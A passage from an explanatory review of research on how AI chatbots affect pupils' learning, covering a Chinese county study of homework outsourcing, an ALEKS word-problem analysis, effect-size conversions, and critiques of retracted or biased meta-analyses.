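The researchers repeated this for every starting month and every later exam, then averaged the results by how long pupils had been using AI. A simpler regression would also compare new users with pupils who had started earlier. The earlier starters' scores might already be falling, which would make the new users' losses look smaller. The simpler method gives an average loss of 10.4%, compared with 13.5% for the researchers' method.

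By these estimates, six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. The exam loss grew for about six months and then levelled off, so the average loss over all the months since pupils started is smaller, about 13%.

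Younger pupils lost more than older ones, 24% in junior high school compared with 17% in senior high school. The third of pupils with the best marks in September 2022 lost 24%, and the third with the lowest marks lost 16%. The pattern was similar for television, where children whose parents had read to them had the most to lose.

### The entrance exams

Chinese pupils take an exam at the end of grade 9 that decides which high school they can enter, and another at the end of grade 12 that decides university admission. Both cover several years of work, and experts from outside the school write and mark them. These two exams measure lasting skill better than the monthly exams, which teachers write and which mostly test recent lessons.

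The paper's abstract reports that entrance-exam scores fell by 18% and 24%, but those figures apply only to pupils who had been using AI for at least two years.

| Estimated effect in June 2025 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam, all AI users | −7% | −7% |
| Entrance exam, users for two years or more | −24% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, all AI users in the same grades | −14% | −11% |

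The average loss is so much smaller because most users had started recently. If a tenth of users lost 24% and the rest lost 5%, the average loss would be 6.9%. Strömberg and colleagues think the loss builds slowly because recent users had learned most of the exam material without AI, as a ninth-grader who started using it in January 2025 would have.

They also compared users with non-users in the same class, adjusting for earlier scores and family background, and found a loss of about 5% on each exam. But each pupil takes an entrance exam only once, so nobody can check whether future users and non-users were on parallel trends in these exams. The baseline for the two-year figures is a monthly exam taken before the pupil began using AI, which is a different kind of test from the entrance exam. Reassuringly, the twelfth-graders who later used AI and those who never did had scored almost the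 same on the high-school entrance exam in 2022.

The falls of 24% and 18% apply only to two-year users. *The 50 Percent Problem* (Riley, 2026), an essay that did much to publicise the study, first gives them as the fall in overall student performance, though it later describes them correctly. The researchers calculated that AI had lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 9.9% by June 2025, counting users and non-users together.

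### Inferring outsourcing from the clock

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils typed into their chatbots, so they inferred homework outsourcing from how long assignments took. Pupils who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, and those who took longer got better marks in both homework and exams. More than half of AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes. These pupils got very high homework marks, about what a chatbot would get on similar questions, but very low exam scores.

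The researchers counted a pupil as outsourcing if homework took less than 50 minutes. By that definition, 58% of AI users were outsourcing, as were 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. With a stricter limit of 45 minutes, the shares were 34% and 50%. Riley's essay takes its title from the 50% figure but applies it to all pupils, when it describes only those who had used AI for more than five months.

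Rushed homework, top homework marks and failed exams together are good evidence that many users were handing in a chatbot's work. A pupil who had lost interest in school might also rush homework and fail exams, but would not get top homework marks without help.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their scores before they started using AI had been close to average, so they were not unusually strong pupils. Riley reports that Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, took this to mean that AI isn't really the problem, since users who study as long as other pupils do at least as well. But if AI harms learning by shortening homework, comparing only pupils who spent the same time on it hides that harm. Strömberg told Riley that among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four spent more than 65 minutes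 on homework.

The results by subject fit the outsourcing explanation less well. The largest losses, averaging 27%, were in social sciences such as politics and geography, while mathematics fell by 22%, English by 17% and Chinese by 9%. Yet 66% of pupils said they used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, against 30 to 40% for each of the other subjects. If 40% of all pupils used AI for geography, they made up half of the AI users. They would have had to lose 54% in geography for the average AI user to lose 27%, unless the other users lost ground too. Pupils may have under-reported their use, or outsourcing in one subject may have weakened their study habits in all of them. But because the largest losses came where reported use was low, the cause could also be something that lowers marks in every subject, with or without a chatbot.

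### When pupils choose to start

The Chinese pupils chose when to start using AI, much as the families in Hornik's El Salvador study chose when to buy a television.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users were similar before the users started using AI. In the ten months before they started, users' exam scores moved in parallel with those of pupils who never used AI, and the two groups' averages differed by only about 0.2%. Their family backgrounds were also similar, and the biggest difference was that 16% of users had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, compared with 12.5% of non-users. The loss was still 20% when the comparison group also included pupils who had not yet started using AI.

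This is much stronger evidence than PISA provides, because PISA has no record of pupils' earlier performance. Still, parallel trends before a pupil starts using AI can't show what would have happened afterwards without it. For example, the fifth of pupils who still weren't using AI in June 2025 may have had stricter parents, whose influence mattered more as chatbots and other distractions spread.

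Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. If AI displaces learning, losses should grow with use, as they did here. But pupils reported their hours only once, at the end, so some may have been using AI heavily because they had already fallen behind.

### Dates recalled from memory

The researchers could not check whether pupils had looked up their registration dates. If pupils gave dates that were too late, their scores should have started falling before the reported date, but the scores didn't. If the dates were too early, for example because a pupil registered months before using the app much, the loss would appear to build more slowly but end up just as large.

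Strömberg and colleagues estimate the loss after five months of use for pupils who started at different times. The largest loss, about 25%, is in early 2023, among pupils who said they had started in autumn 2022, some of them in September or October. But ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November, and it was banned in mainland China, where a few pupils reached it through a virtual private network (VPN). Some pupils may have been using older, weaker systems. If they actually started with ChatGPT in December, the largest loss in the data developed within two or three months of using early tools, while the typical loss took six months.

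This matters little for the main estimate, because most users started much later, but it is more of a problem for the entrance exams. A pupil with two years of AI use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, two months before Doubao launched. The 24% and 18% losses therefore come from pupils who used unusual tools and whose starting dates are the least certain.

### Family trouble, new phones and classmates

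In *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, raised another possibility, that some of the effects the study attributed to AI came from parents' absence. In parts of China, many parents leave to work elsewhere, and their children's results suffer. These children may also turn to chatbots when a parent leaves.

Strömberg and colleagues answer that such collapses hardly ever happen without AI. Only five pupils who were not using AI had a fall of more than 20% over six months. A note to one of their graphs counts four falls of 12% or more in 212,370 observations. The two counts conflict, but such falls are very rare by either one. Demombynes accepts that family trouble can't explain most of the loss, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

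Pupils who started using chatbots in January 2025 provide better evidence against the objection that scores fell because parents left home. Use in the county jumped that month, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the release would not have caused parents to leave. Five months later, these pupils' exam scores were 16% lower than they would otherwise have been.

A first smartphone is harder to rule out as the cause of a large fall in marks, because a child who gets one may install a chatbot, games and video apps in the same week. Large falls are rare among non-users, but that doesn't rule out the phone, because a pupil who gets a phone and a chatbot together becomes a user. Phones alone are unlikely to lower pupils' marks by a fifth, though, given how little scores changed when American schools locked phones away.

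Classmates could also distort the comparison. Teachers might write easier exams once most of a class was using AI, or AI users with free evenings might distract non-users. To check for easier exams, the researchers used the county-wide exams for grades 9 and 12, which are the same at every school. The loss on these was about 23%, slightly more than on the teachers' own exams. They also found no significant link between non-users' performance and the share of AI users in their class. Their estimate rules out a loss of more than about 3% for a non-user whose class went from no AI users to all AI users.

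### The size of the loss

Demombynes calls the effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. Strömberg and colleagues express the 20% loss as 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the gain from the Nigerian tutoring programme, although the 1.4 figure depends heavily on which standard deviation they use.

They point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish experiment. But the Turkish exam closely matched the practice problems, while the Chinese exams covered whole subjects. The Chinese pupils also still spent about 35 hours a week in class, and the time they saved on homework was 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of all study time. For that to lower exam marks by 20%, an hour of homework would have to matter far more than an average hour of study.

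Outsourcing homework might impair learning, because homework gives pupils much of their retrieval practice. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that pupils who outsourced weekend homework also outsourced weekday homework and work in school, which the platform did not record.

Results from other countries give more reason for caution. If ordinary use of AI had lowered pupils' marks elsewhere by anything like a fifth, average PISA science scores should have dropped visibly between 2022 and 2025, but they held steady. PISA tests general skills, so the 7% loss on the entrance exams is the closer comparison, but even a loss of that size would be hard to miss. The loss may have been larger in this county because Chinese secondary schools depend more on homework, or because outsourcing was more common there. Part of the estimated loss may also have causes other than AI.

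Some of the loss may be temporary. Its size after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. The researchers found the same decline when they followed one group of early users over time, and they suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting.

### Word problems and graph problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year, rather than asking people about AI. Their data cover 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025, from grade 5 to first-year university algebra.

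Some ALEKS problems are text, such as questions about mixtures or rates of travel, so a pupil can paste one into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Others require the pupil to read a graph and manipulate it on the screen, which early chatbots could not do. If pupils had started using chatbots for homework, they should have spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT came out, but not less time on graph problems.

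This difference-in-differences design compares kinds of problem, whereas the Chinese study compared kinds of pupil. It is closer to the television studies because pupils had no control over when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A pandemic, a weaker year group or a change to the platform should affect both kinds of problem, so the comparison removes much of their influence.

| Learners | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, by autumn 2025 | Plausible range |
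|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| University algebra | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

A word problem that used to take a high-school pupil five minutes would now take about three and a half. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute the pattern across grades to older pupils doing more of their work unsupervised and having easier access to chatbots. The grade 5 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is consistent both with no change and with a fall almost as large as the middle-school estimate.

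For high-school and university students, the parallel trends assumption fails slightly. Before ChatGPT, they had been getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.5% to 1% a quarter. If that drift had continued, the true fall would be larger than the table shows, about 37% for high school. But the drift seems to have been cyclical, so it might not have continued.

### With a supervisor in the room

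Pupils might have become faster at word problems for a harmless reason, such as better teaching. To test this, the researchers looked at a test that more than 400 American universities and colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others take it at home, unsupervised. After ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% on unsupervised tests. It did not change on supervised tests, with a plausible range of about 3% either way.

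This makes it very likely that AI use explains the faster answers on unsupervised tests. The evidence is less direct for homework, because the test-takers were university entrants and the comparison covers the time they spent on a test. Researchers could not repeat the comparison for thirteen-year-olds practising at home, because their homework has no supervised version.

Students who do badly on the placement test can practise on the platform and retake the test. The researchers used the retake to look for a loss of knowledge. The platform normally picks each question based on the student's performance, which would distort a comparison over time, but it picks one question in 30 at random. On these random questions, the odds of a correct answer under supervision fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

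A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller fall in the share of students who answer correctly. If 60% would otherwise have answered correctly, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting the odds by a quarter gives 1.125, or about 53% answering correctly. The plausible range runs from 46% to just under 60%.

The range is wide because the sample is small. The study has millions of records on time, but its result on knowledge rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, or fewer than five answers per question per quarter on average. To see how easily chance could produce the result, Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times. A difference as large as the real one appeared in about 6% of the shuffles, or 3% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

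The odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why students got better at word problems at home and worse at them under supervision. In their account, students practised with chatbots and did not learn, then used chatbots again on unsupervised tests.

But the same results could have two separate causes, with chatbots raising the scores of students who take the test at home and weaker reading lowering the scores of supervised students. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and teenagers' reading was declining before ChatGPT. The data show no decline in word problems before 2023, but they start only in mid-2020, and a slow decline would be hard to see in so few answers. Weaker readers might also be expected to take longer on word problems, but supervised students' times did not change,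 which counts against the reading explanation.

The researchers can't tell whether the students who practised with AI are the ones who later failed a question, because the practice records and placement tests come from different groups. They also never observed AI use directly. The fall in knowledge was among university entrants, who are about 18 or older, but for schoolchildren the researchers measured only time.

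Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, and the fifth had been an intern there. The company has little to gain from showing that students can cheat on its unsupervised placement test, but it could benefit if universities paid for more supervision or schools assigned more of its graph problems. FutureEd, an American education think tank, points out that a single study like this can't settle how much AI harms learning.

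Newer models will make the study hard to repeat, because pupils can now give a chatbot a picture of a graph and AI agents can operate a web page. As pupils use AI for graph problems too, the gap between the two kinds of problem will shrink even if they outsource more of their work. Television researchers similarly lost their comparison once every city had a station.

### Copying before chatbots

Students were copying homework long before 2022. MIT News described MIT research linking copied homework to much less learning. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang then followed 2,433 students in 12 lecture courses at Rutgers University over eleven years. Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades* reports that the share of students who did worse on exams than on homework rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. Students who looked up their answers online got higher homework marks,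 but their exam grades were half a letter to a full letter lower.

In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang asked students how they had done their homework. Only those who worked out their own answers benefited from the homework. Sean Kang, a learning scientist who was not involved in the research, told Science News for Students that copying is only one possible explanation, because the study did not randomly assign students to search for answers or work them out. Weaker students may copy more. The participants were also university students, whose courses probably relied on homework less than secondary school courses do.

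Strömberg and colleagues found the same combination of higher homework marks and lower exam marks in China, so chatbots may have made the old habit of copying easier and more common. If so, a study that starts in 2022 compares AI users with pupils who may already be copying in other ways, and it would understate the harm of outsourcing in general.

The Chinese data contain surprisingly little sign of this older kind of copying. Almost no pupil without AI averaged less than 50 minutes per assignment, although a pupil who regularly copied from a friend or a website should have finished much sooner. Teachers may have set questions with no answers online, or pupils may have had no time to copy from each other over a weekend. Pupils who took up AI did not have short homework times beforehand, which suggests that the first to try chatbots were not those who already copied in other ways.

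### Bans and outages

A government ban or a server outage takes a chatbot away from everyone at once, whether or not they want to stop using it. That would remove the problem of pupils choosing for themselves whether to use AI. No study appears to have used a ban or an outage to measure what pupils learned, and research on adults suggests why this would be difficult.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, among more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block increased. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with a version covering more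 than 36,000 users, in which they found instead that less experienced programmers' output rose briefly.

That reversal shows how fragile results from a short ban can be. A ban that people can get round is also a weak treatment. Four weeks is very little time for skills to recover, and fewer pupils relied on chatbots in spring 2023 than do now.

Outages are shorter still. In July 2023 ChatGPT had problems for about a day, and Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that users were complaining that they couldn't do their homework. An outage like this could show how much pupils depend on the tool that evening, by how much worse their homework gets without it, but it could not show how much skill they had failed to build over the previous months.

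Riley notes that Chinese AI companies regularly disable their products during the national entrance exams. This helps prevent cheating, but the shutdowns are nationwide and come only after pupils have finished studying, so they provide no comparison group of pupils who spent the year learning without AI.

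## Putting the effect sizes on one scale

Researchers have described the possible harm from screens and AI as "17% worse", "28 points", "1.4 SD" and "0.4% of the variation". Each figure uses a different unit, so readers can't rank them as they stand.

A percentage loss depends on where the scale starts. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points below the control group's average of 32.1, a loss of 17%. If the teachers had added easy questions worth 30 points that every pupil got right, the control group would have averaged 62.1. The same 5.4-point gap would then have been a loss of 9%, with no change in what the pupils had learned.

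The standard deviation avoids this problem because it compares the gap with the spread of scores:

Effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD of the scores

The larger of two effects in percentages can be the smaller in SDs. In the Chinese county, Strömberg and colleagues found that AI raised homework marks by 18% and lowered monthly exam scores by 20%. In SDs, the homework gain (1.9) is larger than the exam loss (1.4), because homework marks varied less from pupil to pupil.

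The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so it makes small links look even smaller. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for about 0.4% of the variation. A correlation can also be expressed as a gap in SDs between a child whose viewing is one SD above average and a child whose viewing is one SD below. They are two SDs apart in viewing, so the expected gap in their scores, in SDs, is twice the correlation.

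### The conversions

The two chatbot groups finished 5.0 points apart on the Turkish exam, which Contractor and Reyes list as 0.18 SD, so one SD was about 28 points. PISA's scale has an SD of about 100 points. For the Chinese entrance exams, 18% of the average score equals 1.3 SD and 24% equals 1.5 SD, so one SD is about 15%. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives the approximate gap in SDs.

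| Result as reported | Arithmetic | In SD | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish exam after practice with a plain chatbot: 17% worse | 5.4 ÷ 28 | −0.19 | Randomly chosen classes, straight after practice |
| Chinese monthly exams, 6 to 10 months after starting AI: 1.4 SD worse | 1.4 × ½ | about −0.7 | Changes among users and non-users |
| Chinese entrance exams, all AI users: 7% worse | 7 ÷ 15 × ½ | about −0.2 | Changes among users and non-users |
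| American placement test under supervision: odds of a correct answer 25% lower | ln 0.75 × 0.55 | −0.16 | Word and graph problems, university entrants |
| PISA science, daily AI drafting: 28 points lower | 28 ÷ 100 | −0.28 | Daily users and non-users in a survey |
| Reading and memory, heaviest social media users: up to 5 points lower | 5 ÷ 15 | up to −0.33 | Heavy and light users in a survey |
| Television and achievement: correlation of −0.05 | 2 × −0.05 | −0.10 | Heavy and light viewers in surveys |
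| Early American television: losses above 0.03 SD a year ruled out | 0.03 × 5 | at worst −0.15 | Cities that got television early and late |
| Technology and teenage well-being: at most 0.4% of the variation | 2 × √0.004 | at most −0.13 | Heavy and light users in surveys |

The last row does not measure skill. The television limit is based on the assumption that each of five years does equal harm. The survey rows may reflect differences between children that existed before they used the medium. The conversion changes only the unit, so a well-measured −0.10 and a confounded −0.10 look the same.

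### Why the Chinese figure halves

The 1.4 SD loss is measured against the spread of pupils' average marks across seven to nine subjects. A pupil who is strong in mathematics and weak in history ends up near the middle, so averages vary less than marks in any one subject. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the averages vary roughly half as much. Most education research uses the spread within one subject, which makes the loss about 0.7 SD. For mathematics alone, Strömberg and colleagues estimate 0.84 SD. Halving the entrance-exam figure assumes that averaging also halves the spread of entrance-exam marks.

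The same arithmetic may explain why teachers were slow to react. A mathematics teacher sees only the mathematics mark, and among pupils not using AI, a six-month fall as large as the estimated effect happens in a single subject in about 4% of monthly observations. A fall that large almost never happens to these pupils' average across subjects.

The halving also points to something odd in the data. If every subject has the same spread and every pair of subjects has the same correlation *r*, then:

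Spread of the average ÷ spread of one subject = √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*)

With eight subjects, a ratio of one half requires *r* to be about 0.14. Pupils who do well in one school subject usually do well in others, so 0.14 is surprisingly low. The monthly exams, which teachers write themselves, may be noisy measures of skill.

The Chinese loss is therefore a little over twice the Nigerian tutoring gain of 0.31 SD, rather than more than four times, as in the comparison Demombynes made for the World Bank. The comparison is still uneven because the Chinese figure describes pupils who used AI for months, while the Nigerian one averages over everybody who won a place on a six-week programme, including pupils who seldom came.

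### How much schooling is 0.28 SD?

Schools often prefer to think in months of learning, but the conversion depends heavily on how much students are assumed to learn in a year. At the OECD's estimate of 20 points a year, the PISA gap of 28 points equals 1.4 years.

Research on the pandemic leads to a different conversion between SD and school years. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, put the loss from school closures at about 0.12 SD, or 30% of a school year. At that rate, a full year is worth 0.4 SD and the PISA gap is worth 0.7 years. Kraft (2020), in a guide to interpreting effect sizes, warns that yearly gains differ greatly between grades, so a conversion based on one age group can mislead about another.

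The pandemic loss is more useful as a check on plausibility. If drafting with AI had caused the whole PISA gap, daily users would have lost more than twice as much learning as the average pupil lost to school closures. The Chinese loss of 0.7 SD would be nearly six times the pandemic loss, even though those pupils still spent 35 hours a week in class. The entrance-exam loss of about 0.2 SD is easier to believe, though still large.

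### What counts as large

For decades, researchers called an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these cut-offs in the 1960s, based on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. He recommended using them only when there was no better basis.

Kraft built a better basis for comparison from nearly 750 randomised trials in education. The median effect was 0.10 SD, and only a tenth of the effects exceeded 0.47, according to the Center for Global Development's summary. On Kraft's scale, effects below 0.05 are small, those from 0.05 to 0.19 are medium, and those of 0.20 or more are large. Other evidence suggests that even these benchmarks are generous. Kraft cites 141 trials for American and British funding bodies that averaged only 0.06 SD. In a later paper, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023),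 Kraft found that 36% of trial effects were below 0.05 SD and argued that many more failures are never published.

The Tennessee gain from Khan Academy with an AI tutor (0.06 to 0.08 SD a year) therefore counts as medium, and the Sierra Leone gain (0.26 SD) as large. Under Cohen's cut-offs, the first would be negligible and the second small. The trials behind Kraft's benchmarks came from high-income countries, as the Center for Global Development also notes, so his benchmarks may suit Tennessee better than Sierra Leone.

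The scale applies only to causal studies that use standardised achievement tests. It doesn't justify calling the PISA gap a "large effect", because nobody has shown that the gap is an effect. Kraft gives the example of taller pupils, who score higher than shorter ones only because they tend to be older.

### Do small effects add up?

Phone pouches changed test scores by around 0.01 SD a year, and many of the links between screens and children's outcomes are small. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that researchers dismiss such small effects too easily. A correlation of 0.05 explains very little about any single event, but its consequences can accumulate when the same influence acts on a person repeatedly. This argument fits phone use and homework well because children do both almost every day.

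How much a small effect matters then depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose a tool costs a child 0.02 SD every year for twelve years. If nothing fades, the child ends up 0.24 SD behind. If teaching and revision repair 30% of the accumulated loss each year, the total never gets beyond about 0.07 SD:

Total loss = 0.02 × (1 − 0.7¹²) ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 0.066

Effects in education often fade, and Kraft reports that those measured straight after a programme are usually larger than those measured months or years later. But a gap in fractions could widen once algebra begins, in which case adding up the yearly losses would understate the harm. This question matters less for television because Gentzkow and Shapiro tested pupils years after their preschool viewing, so their estimate already includes any growth or fading up to then.

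Critics of the case for small effects reply that a small association may be entirely due to confounding, and that a confounded association does not accumulate into a larger effect with repetition. Weak confounding is enough to produce a small association. If strict parenting has a correlation of −0.2 with television viewing and 0.25 with achievement, it creates a correlation of −0.05 between viewing and achievement (−0.2 × 0.25), even if television has no effect. This equals the average correlation in the 23 television studies.

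Large effects are harder to explain by confounding. To produce a loss of 0.7 SD among the Chinese pupils, a hidden cause would need a correlation of about 0.5 with both taking up AI and falling marks. Funder and Ozer's argument is therefore strongest when the study design, such as a randomised trial, already gives good reason to think the effect is real. For the television and social media surveys, confounding is the more pressing problem.

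### How the test changes the number

The same teaching can produce very different effect sizes on different tests. Kraft reports that effects on tests written by researchers or covering a specialised topic are often two to four times larger than effects on broad standardised tests.

In the best-known example, from the 1980s, students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had pupils learn probability or cartography for three or four weeks, and those with a tutor finished 2 SD ahead of those in ordinary lessons. In later trials, pupils received intensive daily tutoring for a year, and their gains on standardised mathematics tests were between a twentieth and an eighth as large.

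The AI trials show the same tendency. The gain in Nigeria was 0.31 SD on the programme's own test but 0.21 SD on the schools' English exam. The average loss in China was about half as large on the entrance exams as on the monthly ones.

These features exaggerate losses as well as gains, and the Turkish exam closely matched the practice just before it. If a broad test reduced the measured loss by as much as Kraft's comparison suggests, the loss would fall from 0.19 SD to between 0.05 and 0.10 SD. This is only a rough estimate, because Kraft's comparison comes from programmes meant to help pupils.

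Noisy tests instead shrink effect sizes, because random error widens the spread of scores by which the gap is divided. If only half the variation on a short quiz reflects real knowledge, a true gain of 0.40 SD will appear as 0.28 SD (0.40 × √0.5). The five-question test at Middlebury may therefore have understated what the students learned that day, even though its narrow topic and short delay would have inflated the result.

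### Publication bias and pooled estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. The average is useful when the studies measure the same thing and all their results are available. Most research on AI in education meets neither condition.

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In a trial with 25 pupils in each group, chance alone can produce large gaps between groups this small, so a gain must reach about 0.57 SD to be statistically significant. If journals accepted only significant gains, the published average for trials of this size would exceed 0.57 SD even if the teaching had no effect.

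Because of such selection, small studies report larger effects than big ones, and results that just miss significance are unusually rare. Statisticians use both patterns to estimate what the average effect would have been if every study had been published. *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (RoBMA) runs many such corrections and weights each by how well it fits the data.

Correcting for publication bias cut the median effect from 0.37 to 0.26 SD in psychology and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics, according to *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (2024). Luskova and colleagues found signs of selective reporting in the research on pandemic learning loss, but RoBMA and a method with different assumptions both still gave a loss of about 0.12 SD.

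### The retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis

The most widely shared pooled estimate for AI comes from a meta-analysis of 51 studies that Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025. They reported that ChatGPT raised students' learning performance by 0.87 SD and recommended its broad use across grade levels. Only a tenth of the trials in Kraft's collection had effects at least half that size.

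Other researchers soon challenged it. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* listed many errors in the figures Wang and Fan took from the original studies and asked the editors to consider retraction. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* re-analysed the results and found no remaining evidence of a benefit after correcting for this bias.

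The underlying studies had problems that no correction could fix. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, examined 46 comparisons from the meta-analysis and asked whether the ChatGPT and control groups had the same teaching methods, practice for the test and study time. Only three clearly did. In many others, the ChatGPT group got feedback or help with problems and the control group got none, so any kind of help might have produced the gain. Most of the rest failed only because the studies left out information, and 29 of the 46 passed when they gave unclear studies the benefit of the doubt.

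In eight comparisons, students could use ChatGPT during the final test, so those results measured assisted performance. Lawson and colleagues also found that one of the 51 articles was a duplicate, one had itself been withdrawn, one had no suitable control group and one was another meta-analysis.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, explaining that discrepancies undermined "the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis" (quoted in GovTech). By then, other researchers had cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Strömberg and colleagues, whose own results point the other way, still cited it as a source on average effects in June 2026.

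Deng and colleagues' 2025 estimate, the other prominent one, is a gain of 0.70 SD. It has not been retracted, but it draws on many of the same studies. Lawson and colleagues found that six of its 63 comparisons clearly matched the groups on all three features, and that seven allowed ChatGPT during the test. In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich and colleagues (2025) also checked some of the studies and found that only a small minority had a clear treatment, a clear control group and a valid measure of learning.

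### What remains after correction

The largest re-analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* by Bartoš and colleagues, combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average gain from roughly 0.6 SD to 0.20 SD. The credible interval, the range in which the average probably lies, was 0.00 to 0.32.

Very few of the studies found an effect close to the average. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD. They looked for types of study with consistent benefits and found none.

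Four experiments described earlier show how such an average misleads. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot lost 0.19 SD, and the adults in the second online fractions experiment lost 0.20. The Middlebury students were 0.21 SD ahead after a week, and the pupils in Sierra Leone gained 0.26. The simple average is a gain of 0.02 SD, which would suggest that AI makes no difference, though none of the four experiments found that.

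Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA pulls real effects towards zero. The method gives some weight to the possibility that the effect is exactly zero, and its starting assumptions about effect sizes shrink the estimate further. So the corrected 0.20 SD may be too low, and an estimate near zero does not prove that AI has no effect. But this objection does not make the raw figure reliable, because it doesn't address unequal groups or tests taken with ChatGPT.

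Pooled estimates for single subjects vary almost as much:

- *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI and mathematics learning that its researchers keep updating, puts the corrected gain at 0.50 SD, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72. It found little sign of publication bias.
- *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming. Its average learning gain stays between 0.06 and 0.21 SD whichever single study the researchers leave out, again with no sign of publication bias.
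- Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, pooled 228 studies and reported a correlation of 0.53 between AI and cognitive outcomes. If that stands for a comparison of two equal groups, it equals about 1.25 SD, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil past nearly 90% of the class.

No plausible teaching tool works as well as the last figure implies. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* attributes much of the overstatement in this literature to the choice of outcome measures. According to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of these meta-analyses and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims or had adequately checked for publication bias.

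### A disputed paper on thinking and AI

Weak evidence of harm also circulates. In April 2026, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo, the head of a consulting firm, on 1,923 American and Canadian adults who did work-like tasks with AI. The title referred to cognitive harm and to executive function, the mental skills for planning and self-control. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, promoted the paper, and *Time* covered it.

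Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* describes the problems critics then found. Three researchers at the University of Bern said that some of the reported results appeared mathematically impossible. The bars in one chart did not match their labels, and one cited paper did not exist. About 600 participants were supposedly senior leaders or executives, who are very hard to recruit. The study measured confidence and reliance on AI and did not test executive function or cognitive harm.

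Baldeo replied that the chart contained a rendering error, supplied a different reference and gave the journal proof of ethics approval. She also said the study was exploratory and did not claim that AI causes cognitive decline. The journal opened an investigation, which is not a finding of misconduct. But even if every number is correct, a survey of adults' confidence cannot show whether children lose skills.

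### The Stanford sift

Walker and colleagues at Stanford discard studies that cannot support a causal conclusion, rather than averaging every study. By the end of June 2026, their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and 52 of them (about 3%) met the team's standard for strong causal evidence.

Twenty of the 52 studies came from the team's earlier review. For the update, the researchers started with 868 new papers and found 201 randomised trials or studies with a comparison group among them. A language model screened most of these for faults such as unequal groups, unreliable tests and participants dropping out. People then read 97 papers and accepted 32.

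Forty-two of the 52 studies covered tools that students use. The review's summary tables show that only 17 of these included school pupils, and only one, the ALEKS study, included children below grade 6. That study measured time rather than skill for its fifth-graders. Five of the new studies took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none.

The repository relies mainly on one archive of preprints (papers posted before journal review), and Walker and colleagues accept that it may miss work published elsewhere. The 52 do not include the Nigerian tutoring trial, which found one of the largest gains, or the Chinese county study, which found the largest loss.

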